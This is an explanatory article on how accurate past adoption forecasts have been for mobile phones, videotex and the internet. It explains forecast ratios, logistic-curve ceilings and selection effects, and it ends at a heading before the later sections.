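# How accurate forecasts of consumer technology adoption have been, from mobile phones to AI

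## What an adoption forecast says and how it is scored

An adoption forecast is an estimate of how many people or households will have begun to use a product by a stated date. Banks, consultancies, market research firms and technology companies have published such forecasts since the 1980s, first for mobile phones and later for the internet, smartphones, social networks, streaming services and AI. Telephone companies need them to decide how big a network to build, and investors need them to value firms that have no profits yet. Many of the products they covered have become common. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated in November 2026 that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet, and that 84% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone.

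The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines a technology forecast as any prediction of the invention, timing, performance or spread of a machine or process. An adoption forecast takes the machine or process as given and predicts only its spread, often as penetration, the percentage of a stated population that has adopted it. The forecast's horizon is the time between its publication and the date it refers to.

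### Who makes the forecasts and who pays for them

Analysts at investment banks write for fund managers, who use the forecasts to choose shares. For a long time fund managers paid for this research through the commissions on their trades, so a bank's forecast of mobile subscribers often had no separate price. The FCA's *Investment research payment optionality for fund managers* (2025), a policy statement from Britain's financial regulator, describes how the European rules called MiFID II split the two charges, after which most fund managers paid for research from their own resources. A British review concluded in 2023 that the split had harmed the supply of research, and in May 2025 the regulator published rules that let fund managers combine the payments again. In the United States, according to the law firm Burness Paull, payment through commissions is prevalent.

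Market research firms sell subscriptions. Gartner's *2025 Annual Report* lists 13,300 client enterprises for its research division, which took in $5.1 billion that year, mostly from multi-year contracts. The clients are largely executives who choose technology for their own organisations, but technology makers accounted for a little under a quarter of Gartner's contract value in 2024. Trade bodies sell subscriptions too. GSMA Intelligence's *Global mobile penetration* (2012), a 20-page report from the research arm of the mobile operators' association, is included in an annual subscription that covers more than 200 reports a year.

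A consultancy studies a market for a single client, who usually keeps the result. For example, a mobile operator considering a new network might commission a study of its own market. Gartner has a separate division for this kind of work, which earned $552 million in 2025, about a ninth of what Gartner earned from subscriptions.

Companies also forecast the adoption of their own products and provide these forecasts free to shareholders, lenders and suppliers. Such a forecast is also a target, because the company can spend money to make it come true. The National Research Council warns forecasters to expect bias in data from anyone with an interest in how others interpret the data. Only a comparison of past forecasts with actual adoption can show whether that interest biases adoption forecasts, and in which direction.

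### Users, subscriptions, shipments and revenue

The phrase "mobile users" has meant both people and mobile connections, and the two totals differ widely. In October 2012, GSMA Intelligence put the world total at 6.6 billion connections, excluding those between machines. About a tenth were inactive, and research in 39 countries found an average of 1.85 SIM cards per user, so the remaining 5.9 billion connections belonged to about 3.2 billion people. Penetration was 45% by people and close to 100% by connections. A hypothetical forecast of 4.5 billion mobile users in 2012 would have been 1.3 billion too high if it meant people and 2.1 billion too low if it meant total connections.

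Mobile connections still outnumber subscribers. GSMA's *The Mobile Economy 2026* (2026) gives 8.8 billion connections and 5.8 billion subscribers. For 2025, ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025) gives 112 mobile subscriptions per 100 people worldwide, while ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) puts ownership at 82% of people aged ten and over. Phone ownership also differs from internet use, because some phones only make calls and some people go online with a parent's phone. Africa had 92 mobile subscriptions per 100 inhabitants in 2025, but 66% of people owned a phone and 36% used the internet. A forecast of 60% "mobile penetration" for the continent could therefore be far too low, nearly right or far too high, depending on whether it was scored against subscriptions, ownership or internet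 use.

Fixed-line subscriptions per person, by contrast, understate adoption because a household shares one line. High-income countries had 39 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 inhabitants in 2025. In a country with 2.5 people to a household, 40 lines per 100 people would put a line in every home, so a rate near 40 can mean that little growth is left.

Online services have no lines or SIM cards to count, so their owners report active users, meaning people who used the service within a stated period. Someone who opens an app only on the first of each month counts as a monthly user but, in most weeks, not as a weekly one.

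Shipments include replacement devices as well as those sold to new adopters. If 300 million owners replace their phones every three years, manufacturers ship 100 million phones a year without any new adopters. If the owners start replacing them every two years, shipments rise by half but adoption doesn't change. Revenue also depends on price. Suppose a forecaster expects 100 million subscribers at $20 a month, and 200 million sign up at $8. The subscriber forecast was half the actual number, while the revenue forecast of $2 billion a month was 25% higher than the actual $1.6 billion.

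The outcome used to score a forecast is usually an estimate too, even when everyone agrees on the unit. The ITU first estimated that 5.5 billion people were online in 2024. A year later, ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) revised the 2024 figure to 5.8 billion. A forecast of 5.6 billion would have been slightly too high by the first estimate and slightly too low by the revised one. Revisions of around 5% make no difference to a forecast that missed by half, but they can change how a close forecast is scored.

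### Forecast ratio and timing error

The forecast ratio is the forecast divided by the outcome, in the same unit and for the same date. A ratio below 1 means the forecast was too low. The timing error is how many years early or late adoption reached the forecast level.

Suppose a product has 80 million users, an analyst forecasts 200 million in five years, and the actual number is 800 million. The ratio of forecast to outcome is 200/800, or 0.25. The forecast implied growth of about 20% a year, while actual growth averaged about 58%. At a steady 58%, the product would have passed 200 million users after about two years, about three years earlier than forecast.

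The ratio and the error in years can give very different impressions of the same miss. A forecast that is three years behind actual adoption has a ratio of about 0.25 if the product is growing at 58% a year, but about 0.92 if it is growing at 3%. The ratio also depends on the horizon. An analyst who expects 20% annual growth when the actual rate is 58% has a ratio of 0.76 after one year and 0.25 after five, although the error in the growth rate is the same. Including existing users in both totals makes the forecast look more accurate. In the example, the analyst predicted 120 million new users and 720 million came, so the ratio for new users alone is 0.17.

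An ordinary average of forecast-to-actual ratios can be misleading. Ratios of 0.25 and 4 are errors of equal size in opposite directions, but their ordinary average is 2.1, which makes it look as if forecasters tended to guess too high. Their geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product) is 1, which is correct because the two errors cancel out.

A forecast's score can depend heavily on how users are counted. In 2012 GSMA Intelligence forecast that the 3.2 billion mobile subscribers it counted would become 4 billion in five years. Its *Number of unique mobile subscribers worldwide hits five billion* (2017) reported 5 billion that June, a few months before the five years were up. The forecast total was 0.8 times the reported total, and the forecast growth was 0.44 times the reported growth. Both ratios hold only if the firm estimated people from SIM cards the same way in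 both years. If the average user in 2012 had held 1.5 cards instead of 1.85, the 5.9 billion active cards would have belonged to 3.9 billion people, and nearly all of the predicted growth would already have happened.

How good a ratio of 0.8 is depends on how well a simpler method would have done. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, an encyclopedic review of the field, recommend judging every forecast against a simple benchmark, as meteorologists do with the rule that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. A forecast of no change in 2012 would have had a ratio of 0.64, so GSMA Intelligence beat it, but that benchmark is easy to beat when a product is growing. Extending the latest growth rate is a harder benchmark, at least until the market begins to fill.

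The National Research Council doubts that accuracy is the right test of a forecast. It considers a forecast successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. This view has some merit, since an operator that expects 200 million users but builds a network it can cheaply extend loses little when 800 million come. But outsiders can compare a forecast with the outcome more easily than they can judge its effect on decisions, because firms seldom publish the decisions they based on a forecast and nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

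### The logistic curve and the ceiling

Penetration tends to follow an S-shaped path, the diffusion curve: slow, then fast, then slow again. The most common equation for it is the logistic:

dF/dt = rF(1 − F/K)

F is penetration at time t, and dF/dt is the speed at which it rises, in percentage points a year. The constant r is the growth rate when almost nobody has the product. Multiplying r by F makes growth proportional to the number of existing users, on the theory that people take up a product after seeing others with it. The Bass model, a well-known extension, adds people who adopt without seeing others do so. K is the saturation level, or ceiling, at which growth stops. The term in brackets is the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled, and it slows growth as F rises. It is close to 1 at the start, one half when F reaches half of K, where the curve is steepest, and zero when F equals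 K.

The ceiling hardly slows growth in the early years, whatever its level, which is a problem for forecasters. For example, two hypothetical products might both start at 1% of households, one with a ceiling of 90% and r = 0.50, the other with a ceiling of 30% and r = 0.54.

| Year | Ceiling 90%, r = 0.50 | Ceiling 30%, r = 0.54 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
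| 6 | 17% | 14% |
| 8 | 34% | 22% |
| 10 | 56% | 27% |

Over the first four years, the two products' penetration never differs by more than 0.15 of a percentage point, a gap no ordinary household survey could detect. By year 10, one has twice the penetration of the other. If a forecaster in year 4 assumes a 30% ceiling when the true ceiling is 90%, the ratio of forecast to actual penetration in year 10 is 0.47, and the product reaches the forecast level almost three years early. If the forecaster assumes 90% when the true ceiling is 30%, the ratio is 2.1, and the timing error can't be calculated because the product never reaches the forecast level of 56%.

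In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues argue that early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling, and that this reverses past the midpoint. In a small simulation, they drew five noisy points, all before the midpoint, from a curve with a true ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, with far more uncertainty in any single trial. The test was fairly easy because the procedure assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) similarly reports an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings when the data covered only the early and middle parts of a logistic curve.

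Both exercises assume that growth is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues show that if the ceiling has no effect on growth until penetration is halfway to it, the early data contain no information about the ceiling, however precise the measurements. Something like this could easily happen with a consumer product, because the first buyers are enthusiasts, and their behaviour may be no guide to that of the majority who have yet to decide.

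Estimated ceilings are also often too low. Theodore Modis, who wrote the passages on logistic curves in the review by Petropoulos and colleagues, warns that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisy data make this bias worse. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates tend towards twice the current level. In year 4 of the example that would be 14%, less than half of even the lower ceiling. They suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance from the start, in which case it is better treated as an upper bound.

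Forecasters can avoid this statistical problem by taking the ceiling from a source other than the adoption data. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets it equal to the total number of cars and estimates only the growth rate and the timing. This assumes that every car will eventually be electric, which may be reasonable, but a paid subscription service has no such natural total. *Quis pendit ipsa pretia* (2011), a valuation of Facebook, instead estimated the ceiling from the company's user numbers and used the upper limits of the 80% and 95% confidence intervals as its high-growth and extreme-growth cases. Those cases allow for noise around a logistic curve, but not for growth that stops being logistic.

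### Reference class and selection effect

A forecaster can also take the ceiling from the history of a set of earlier products, called the reference class. Someone forecasting adoption of a new home device might look up where adoption of televisions, video recorders and games consoles levelled off, and the answer will depend heavily on which products are included. The National Research Council describes a procedure, due to Green and Armstrong, that makes the choice less arbitrary. Several experts list as many comparable cases as they can and rate each one's similarity to the new case. An administrator then derives the forecast by a rule fixed beforehand, such as adopting the outcome of the case the experts rated most similar.

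The procedure does not protect against a selection effect, which arises because people remember some products or forecasts and forget others. Many forecasts went only to subscribers or to a single client, and those that outsiders still repeat may be the ones that proved spectacularly wrong. With products, people forget the failures. Suppose that of ten products launched in a decade, four ended up in 80% of homes and six in 5%. The average ceiling was 35%, but a forecaster who can recall only the four successes will expect the next product to reach 80%.

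## Mobile phones, 1980 to 2006

The best-known wrong forecast of mobile phone adoption is an estimate of 900,000 subscribers by 2000, which the consultancy McKinsey supposedly gave AT&T in the early 1980s. AT&T ran most of the American telephone network at the time, and its research arm, Bell Laboratories, had developed the cellular system. In the usual version of the story, which WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* repeats, McKinsey made the estimate in 1980 for the United States, the actual number was 109 million, and AT&T decided that mobile phones had little future.

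### The estimate of 900,000

Many retellings rely on a 1999 survey in The Economist, but the figure was in print at least six years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion*, from August 1993, attributes it to "a consultant's study" of the American market without naming the consultant. Sheth and Sisodia, two business professors writing a year or two later, credited the same American figure to Bell Labs. In the newsletter So What?, the figure is McKinsey's estimate for the whole world.

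The estimate was probably real and probably about the United States, since the two earliest accounts agree on both points. McKinsey's role is less certain. The accounts differ on where the estimate came from, though both could be right if Bell Labs adopted a consultant's number. Both date from about ten years later, and neither gives the study's title.

It is also unclear how much the estimate influenced AT&T. The Los Angeles Times wrote only that it "apparently" persuaded executives to play down cellular service. The FCC, the American telecommunications regulator, decided in 1981 to license two cellular operators in every area, one of them a subsidiary of the local telephone company, according to its *Annual Report and Analysis of Competitive Market Conditions* (1995). AT&T gave up its local companies in the break-up of 1984, and they took the cellular business with them, which might well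 have happened whatever the forecast.

If the estimate was for the United States, the forecast ratio is about 0.008, and the country passed 900,000 subscribers in 1987, thirteen years earlier than forecast. If the estimate was for the world, the ratio is about 0.001.

### American forecasts, 1984 to 1994

Other forecasts from the 1980s make the number believable. In the Fortune article *Mobile phones*, Leinster (1984) expected the few subscribers in the first eight American cities to grow to nearly a million by 1990, even if prices did not fall. A car phone then cost about $2,500 with installation. The same year, Donald Porter, marketing director of the operator Telephone and Data Systems, predicted over 2 million American subscribers by the end of the century. This seemed boastful at the time, according to RCR Wireless News' *25 YEARS* (2008).

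*#TBT* (Hill, 2020) reprints a 1999 article from the same trade paper about the industry's early forecasts, many of which assumed that only 1% or 2% of Americans would subscribe. By late 1993 people in the industry were joking about these forecasts, but the new ones they published were also far too low. Analysts that year expected 25 million subscribers by 1997, and in 1994 the FCC expected about 54 million by 2000.

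| Forecast for the United States | Actual number | Forecast ratio | Years early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fortune, 1984: nearly 1 million by 1990 | 5.3 million | 0.19 | 3 |
| Porter, 1984: 2 million by 2000 | 110 million | 0.02 | 12 |
| Analysts, 1993: 25 million by 1997 | 55 million | 0.45 | 3 |
| FCC, 1994: 54 million by 2000 | 110 million | 0.49 | 3 |

The ratios improve greatly between 1984 and 1994, but much of the improvement comes from slower growth, since three of the four forecasts were about three years behind. The FCC's score slightly understates its accuracy, because it forecast cellular service alone and the outcome includes a newer digital service that it licensed separately.

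As in the United States, an early forecast in Australia was too low. Corner (2013) recalls that Telecom, the Australian telephone company, launched its cellular service in 1987 with a forecast of 200,000 users within a decade. The service already had 250,000 in 1991.

### Kelly's comparison of 1996

*Forecasting the mobile communications market* (Kelly, 1996) is one of the few systematic comparisons from the period. Tim Kelly, head of operations analysis at the ITU, presented it to a conference of telecoms forecasters and counted himself among them. He argued that equipment makers, operators and consultancies had all underestimated the market for a decade.

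Forecasts that the trade press published in 1991 and 1992 underestimated how quickly mobile phones would spread. BIS Strategic Decisions had expected 1.9 million European subscribers to GSM, the new digital standard, by 1995. There were over 7 million by the middle of that year, so the forecast was at most 27% of the actual number. For all cellular subscribers in Europe by 2000, EMCI had forecast 11.5 million, ETCO 16 million and PA Consulting 20 million. Europe already had over 19 million by mid-1995, which exceeded the first two forecasts and nearly reached the third. Motorola had forecast 100 million subscribers worldwide by 2000, and there were already just under 80 million at the end of 1995.

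Another firm, Economic Services, had forecast growth of 15% a year, but the actual rate from 1991 to 1995 was 48.8%. Over four years, the forecast rate multiplies a market by 1.7 and the actual rate multiplies it by 4.9, so the ratio of forecast to actual is 0.36.

Kelly chose these examples to show how wrong forecasters had been, so they may be less accurate than the average forecast of the time. His list of forecasts from 1995 is better evidence, because he compiled it before anyone knew the outcome for 2000. The ITU later estimated that there were about 740 million mobile subscriptions at the end of 2000.

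| Forecaster, 1995 | Subscribers worldwide in 2000 | Implied growth a year | Forecast ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motorola | 200 million | 24.0% | 0.27 |
| MTA-EMCI | 246 million | 28.3% | 0.33 |
| ITU | 260 million | 29.5% | 0.35 |
| AT&T | 300 million | 32.7% | 0.41 |
| Ericsson | 350 million | 36.1% | 0.47 |

Even the highest forecast was less than half the outcome. Motorola's was the least accurate, although the company had doubled it since the early 1990s. Gregson (1999), in *Powerful Global Players to Dominate New Millennium*, put the world total at about 315 million at the end of 1998, so four of the five forecast totals were reached at least two years early. Ericsson's was probably reached only a few months later.

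All five forecasters expected growth to slow sharply from its recent rate of nearly 50% a year, but it rose to about 56%. Extending the 48.8% rate from 1995 would have given a forecast of about 580 million, a ratio of 0.79, which is more accurate than all five. The same method would have failed badly soon afterwards. Growth of 48.8% a year from 740 million in 2000 would have led to 8 billion subscriptions in 2006, more than one for every person alive.

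Forecasts for much shorter periods were also too low. In October 2000, the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* repeated a July estimate that the world would have over 600 million subscribers by the end of the year. If it is read as exactly 600 million, this five-month forecast was nearly a fifth too low.

### Why growth did not slow

Kelly mainly attributed the recent misses to a second peak in the growth rate. On a logistic curve, the number of new users rises and then falls, but the percentage growth rate only falls. Mobile phones departed from this pattern in almost every country. In the United States, growth fell from 70% in 1989 to 43% in 1991, then rose to 51% in 1994, according to the industry figures in the FCC's report.

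A curve fitted during the slowdown of 1989 to 1991 would have badly underestimated American mobile phone adoption. A logistic curve through the subscriber totals for the ends of 1987, 1989 and 1991 (1.2, 3.5 and 7.6 million) levels off at about 14 million, or roughly 6% of the population. The country passed that number in 1993. The slowdown reflected the limit of the market at the prices and network capacity of the time, rather than a permanent ceiling.

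The cause of the recovery differed between countries. Kelly attributed New Zealand's recovery to the change from analogue to digital networks. A digital network carries more calls over the same radio spectrum, so an operator can serve more customers at a lower cost. The change was hard to forecast because several standards were competing, and the one with the best specifications was not necessarily the cheapest or the first on sale. Countries that already had good analogue networks, such as the United States and Britain, also had less reason to switch quickly. In Hong Kong, a shortage of capacity had held back growth, which recovered as the shortage eased.

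The Philippine government licensed new operators, and prices fell as five companies competed. The number of subscribers rose from 202,000 to 484,000 in 1995. The monthly charge for a mobile phone, including 20 minutes of calls, was less than half the cost of a fixed line. Japan let customers buy their own handsets from April 1994, and new operators entered in 1995. The number of subscribers in Japan grew by 87% that year.

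American prices followed a similar course somewhat later. Sheth and Sisodia report that the two operators in most areas charged almost identical prices, and that telephone companies were reluctant to make mobile service cheap because it might take business from their fixed lines. After the government released more spectrum in the mid-1990s, the average number of competitors in large cities rose from two to more than four. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, the cost of a minute fell by nearly half between 1995 and 1999, and the average monthly bill fell from $51 to $41. Digital networks and new competitors arrived together, so it's hard to say how much each lowered prices.

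Lower prices brought in more personal users. Sheth and Sisodia give industry figures for the United States. In 1988 business users bought 71% of cellular phones and personal users 25%. By 1994 personal users made up 46.7% of customers, slightly more than business users. Monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $197 in 1985 to about $70 in the mid-1990s. A forecaster who counted travelling salesmen and executives in 1984 might have estimated demand from those groups quite well but missed most of the eventual buyers.

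Forecasters in the 1980s expected prices to fall. Leinster said prices were unlikely to stay constant, and he quoted the head of the electronics retailer Tandy, who thought products other than cars reached the mass market only when they cost less than $1,000. By the mid-1990s basic handsets cost under $100, and operators gave many away to people who signed a contract. Forecasters seem to have underestimated both how far prices would fall and how many people would want a phone at the lower prices.

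Kelly also thought that forecasters had trouble judging whether mobile phones would replace fixed lines or add to them. In the five Nordic countries, the number of new fixed lines fell from 378,000 a year in 1988 to 125,000 in 1992, while the number of new mobile subscribers rose from 161,000 to 249,000 a year. He took this as evidence of substitution, but the fall was nearly three times the rise, so substitution was probably not the only cause. After 1992 both grew. A forecaster who had assumed that mobile phones and fixed lines were sharing a market of constant size would have underestimated how far mobile phones could spread.

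In the late 1990s, prepaid service widened the market further to include teenagers and people with low or irregular incomes, whom operators had often turned away. Prepaid customers buy credit before making calls, so operators need no contract, credit check or monthly bill. By June 1999 the OECD counted 293 million mobile subscribers in its mostly rich member countries, about one for every four people, and noted that growth was still exceeding most past projections.

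### A ceiling set by population

In 1998 Technology Futures, Inc., an American forecasting firm, projected the number of US mobile phone subscribers through 2015. It defined the market as everyone over 14, about 80% of the population, and extrapolated from the previous 13 years of adoption. The projection rose from 55 million subscribers in 1997 to 228 million in 2015, or 91% of the market.

| Year | Projected subscribers | Population over 14, as projected | Actual subscribers | Forecast ratio |
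| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | 79 million | 219 million | 86 million | 0.92 |
| 2000 | 92 million | 221 million | 110 million | 0.84 |
| 2005 | 152 million | 231 million | over 190 million | under 0.80 |
| 2008 | 181 million | 236 million | 266 million | 0.68 |

This was a much better forecast than those of the 1980s. The firm had more data, and it based its ceiling on the population, not on the number of people who already seemed interested. But from the start, growth was faster than the firm expected, and by October 2008 there were more subscriptions than people in its entire market. By 2017 Americans had about 340 million mobile numbers for a population of 325 million.

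The projected ceiling may still have been about right as a forecast of how many people would have a mobile phone. Quite plausibly, 91% of Americans over 14 had one in 2015. If so, the firm's mistake was to assume one subscription per person, and its forecast for 2008 was too low both because of that mistake and because it underestimated the speed of adoption.

The firm forecast the change from analogue to digital more accurately. It expected over half of American subscribers to be using digital phones by 2000, and the Council of Economic Advisers reported that more than half were doing so by the end of 1999. This change was easier to forecast because digital phones were replacing an existing technology, and their largest possible market was all subscribers.

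In about 1999, Gregson's *Lehman Brothers Revises Wireless Growth Estimates for the Positive* reported that the investment bank had also raised its forecast of American mobile phone penetration in 2007, from 50% to 70%. Penetration was about 87% by October 2008, so the revision was in the right direction but probably too small.

### More subscriptions than people

The number of subscriptions can exceed the population because many users have more than one. Some people have separate phones for work and home. Others keep prepaid cards from two or three operators and use whichever is cheapest for a call or has a signal. Prepaid cards cost little to keep, and an operator may count an unused card as a subscription until it cancels the card.

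Mobile users had an average of 1.85 SIM cards each in 2012. At that rate, subscriptions equal the population when 54% of people have a phone, so subscriptions can exceed 100% of the population while nearly half of people have no phone.

Including machines can raise the total further. *Wayne Perry* (Windley, 2004), a set of notes from a talk on the future of wireless, reports that the Japanese operator DoCoMo predicted 500% penetration because each person would have many wireless devices. Such a forecast is not limited by the number of people, and very little can be learned from it about how many of them will have a phone.

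### Forecasts for 2004 and 2006

By the early 2000s, forecasts for the United States were fairly close. ClickZ's *Cutting Cord May Not Cut Costs* reports that the research firm Yankee Group forecast 200 million American subscriptions at the end of 2006, an increase of 50%. Interpolating between the totals for 2005 and 2008 puts the actual number at about 225 million, so the ratio of forecast to actual subscriptions was just under 0.9.

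Worldwide growth was harder to forecast. Strategy Analytics, another research firm, expected subscribers worldwide to rise from nearly 900 million at the end of 2001 to 1.9 billion at the end of 2006, according to InternetNews' *Wireless, Broadband Changing Face of Telecom* (2002). The ITU counted about 2.7 billion subscriptions in 2006, so the ratio of forecast to actual was 0.7. Subscriptions passed 1.9 billion during 2005, more than a year early. The firm had expected growth of 16% a year, and the actual rate was about 23%.

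The firm was almost certainly counting subscriptions when it forecast 1.9 billion, because its starting figure of nearly 900 million is close to the ITU's count of subscriptions for 2001. If it was counting people instead, the forecast might have been accurate or even too high.

Much of the unexpected growth probably came from poorer countries, since forecasts for the United States were more accurate. Sheth and Sisodia cite an estimate that the average income per person in countries launching cellular service would fall from $14,500 in 1984 to $600 by 1998. Income did not predict demand well in these countries. The Economist reported that even very poor people were willing to pay for calls, because in places with bad roads and unreliable post a phone could save a journey or help a trader find a better price.

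At least one prominent forecast was too high. Around the turn of the century, AT&T's chief executive, C. Michael Armstrong, told a car industry conference that more than 2 billion people would have mobile phones by 2004, WardsAuto reported. The ITU counted about 1.8 billion subscriptions at the end of 2004, held by a smaller number of people. The forecast was therefore at least 10% too high, a small error compared with the earlier ones.

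## Home information services and the internet, 1980 to 2005

Forecasts of videotex use in the early 1980s were far too high, unlike forecasts of mobile phone use, which were far too low. Videotex displayed pages of text and simple graphics on a television set or a special terminal. Users sent requests over a telephone line or cable to a central computer, which returned the news, a bank balance or a page from a shop's catalogue. A simpler system, teletext, sent pages one way with the television signal.

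### The videotex forecast of 1982

In 1982 the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, published a study of both systems for the American government's National Science Foundation. The study's best-known forecast was that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century, according to a New York Times story shared on HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982), an early electronic mailing list.

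The same researchers also thought that close to 40% of households could use teletext by the early 1990s (Walton, 1982, *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*). They expected the number of homes with two-way cable to rise from 60,000 in 1981 to 10 million by 1990, growth of about 77% a year. *Two-way cable growth forecast* (Library Systems Newsletter, 1982) lists their reasons. Federal rules already required that cable systems be convertible to two-way use, and most cable franchises would expire within ten years, which would let local governments demand better networks. The researchers also expected local telephone systems to run short of capacity for data.

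These nearer forecasts were much too high. Teletext never caught on in the United States. Carey (1991) reports in *The Market for New Residential Services* that about a million American households, roughly 1%, subscribed to a commercial videotex service of any kind in December 1990. In the early 1980s, companies had forecast between 4 million and 25 million, giving forecast ratios of 4 to 25.

The forecast for 2000 was much more accurate, if home internet access counts as videotex. The Census Bureau found that 41.5% of American households had internet access in August 2000, which gives a ratio of 0.96 for a forecast made 18 years earlier.

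### Why videotex failed

The newspaper publisher Knight Ridder and AT&T launched a videotex service called Viewtron in Florida in October 1983. Subscribers needed a terminal that cost $600 to $900, and they paid $12 a month plus $1 an hour for the telephone line, according to Poynter (2003). After a year Viewtron had 2,700 subscribers. Times Mirror, which owned the Los Angeles Times, launched a similar service called Gateway in 1984 and attracted no more than about 3,000. Both companies shut down their services in 1986.

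In AJR's *The Videotex Debacle* (1994), Gateway's former managing editor describes what went wrong. The service tied up the household's telephone, advertisers' graphics loaded slowly, and some subscribers received bills of more than $50 a month. About 60% of subscribers left each month. An earlier trial with 300 households had suggested that people wanted the service, but the participants had not paid for it.

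Lauren Weinstein, a reader of the mailing list who had three teletext services at home as part of a project, had warned of this in June 1982. He wrote that most trials provided the service free, and that he expected a big change once households had to pay. He also thought many people would be unwilling to tie up their only telephone line. Forecasters could have known about both problems before the commercial services opened.

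Viewtron and Gateway eventually dropped their terminals and sold access to people with personal computers, but this market was still small. Only about 1 million of the country's some 12 million home computers had the modem needed to connect to a telephone line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Times Mirror to End Its Gateway Videotex Service*. Viewtron grew from about 3,000 subscribers to over 20,000 in its last six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986), but it was still losing money.

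Knight Ridder spent more than $50 million on videotex, and analysts put Times Mirror's spending at over $15 million. Tech Monitor reported that Covidea, a home banking service started by AT&T, Chemical Bank and Time, closed after an estimated investment of $50 million.

In France, by contrast, the state telephone company gave its customers free videotex terminals, called Minitels. About six million were in use by the early 1990s, so the price of the terminal was probably a large part of the American problem.

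By 1986 American securities analysts doubted that videotex would ever succeed. One asked why consumers would learn to use it when they already had mail-order catalogues, toll-free numbers and cash machines. Those alternatives explain Gateway's failure well, but they did not stop consumers from taking up online services over the next 15 years.

### The right level and the wrong product

Whether the 40% forecast was correct depends partly on what the researchers meant by videotex. They used the word both for the two-way systems of the day and for any system that provided electronic information to the home. Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex interest remains high* (1982) notes that the wider meaning covered CompuServe and The Source, two services for personal computer owners. That meaning would also cover the internet.

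The researchers were also right about many of the uses. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* finds that they anticipated online shopping and banking, music on demand, more work from home and the loss of privacy. They were less accurate about politics, where they thought videotex might end the two-party system. The writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Binding Uncertainty of the Present*, scores their predictions "KINDA". He notes that people in 1982 imagined households exchanging information with large media companies, whereas much of the web is people communicating with each other.

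But this definition is so wide that the forecast was hard to get wrong, since almost any successor to videotex would qualify. The researchers also expected rapid growth in the 1980s, but nearly all the growth to 40% came after 1993. Only 26% of households had internet access by December 1998, so if the forecast had been for two years earlier, its ratio would have been about 1.5.

It seems fairest to score the forecast as accurate for electronic information services and wrong for videotex. A newspaper could have used the 40% figure to predict when many of its readers could find classified advertisements on a screen, but a company that made videotex terminals would have lost money by relying on it.

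### Morgan Stanley's forecast of internet users

Mary Meeker and Chris DePuy, analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, made one of the most detailed early forecasts of internet use in *The Internet Report* (1996). They estimated that 9 million people used the internet in 1995 and forecast 152 million in 2000. They counted only people with full access to the web who went online at least two or three times a month, because they thought that anyone who used it less was probably borrowing an account. They also forecast that the number of e-mail users would grow from 35 million to 200 million.

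Nobody could count users directly, because a single corporate account might serve one person or 100,000. The analysts relied mainly on the number of hosts, the computers permanently connected to the internet, which had grown by an average of 93% a year since 1990. They checked the result against subscriber numbers and surveys. In one check they multiplied the number of commercial accounts at four large internet providers by 279, the average number of hosts per organisation in a survey, and got about 8 million users. The median organisation in the survey had about 40 hosts, so this check depended heavily on a few very large organisations.

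To make the forecast, they first estimated the number of PC users. They took past and expected shipments, assumed that each computer lasted four years, and subtracted second computers, which gave 144 million users in 1995 and 225 million in 2000. They expected the share of PC users on the internet to rise from 6% to 68%. To check whether growth could be that fast, they looked at Microsoft Windows, which had gone from 3 million users in 1990 to about 115 million.

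The ITU later estimated that about 400 million people were using the internet in 2000. The forecast ratio is therefore 0.38, and the world passed 152 million users in 1998, more than two years early. Internet users far outnumbered even the PC users the analysts had forecast. Their method allowed at most one user per computer, but families, students and the customers of internet cafés shared computers. Their own US forecast for 2000 broke this limit, with 67 million internet users and 63 million PC users.

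As with mobile phones, the forecast was better for the United States than for the rest of the world. The ITU's figures imply about 120 million American users in 2000 and 280 million elsewhere, so the ratios of forecast to actual users are 0.55 and 0.30.

Much of the error came from a low starting number. The ITU put the number of users in 1995 at about 40 million, which is close to Morgan Stanley's estimate for e-mail but more than four times its estimate for the web. The ITU's count then grew tenfold in five years, while Meeker and DePuy had forecast a seventeenfold increase. If they had applied their growth rate to the ITU's starting number, they would have forecast about 680 million users, which is too high.

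Their forecasts for 2010 were less accurate. They expected about 7% of the world's population and just under half of Americans to be using the internet. The ITU's figures for that year are about 29% and 72%, so the ratios of forecast to actual use are 0.24 and just under 0.7. World use passed 7% in 2001, nine years earlier than forecast. The forecasts for 2000 and 2010 imply that the number of users would grow by about 12% a year between those years, but it grew by about 17%.

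Morgan Stanley had an interest in optimistic forecasts. The bank disclosed on every page that it might seek investment banking business from the companies in the report, and those companies would be worth more if the internet grew quickly. The analysts nevertheless called their estimates conservative, which proved true of their estimates of user numbers.

Morgan Stanley also forecast in 1996 that 35 million American homes would have a PC and a modem in 2000. The Census Bureau's 41.5% amounts to nearly 44 million homes with internet access, so the forecast was about 80% of that number. The Institute for the Future's videotex forecast was closer, although it was made 14 years earlier, before the web existed. Some of its accuracy was probably luck, since the Institute is unlikely to have known more in 1982 about American homes in 2000 than Morgan Stanley did in 1996.

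### From 100 million to a billion

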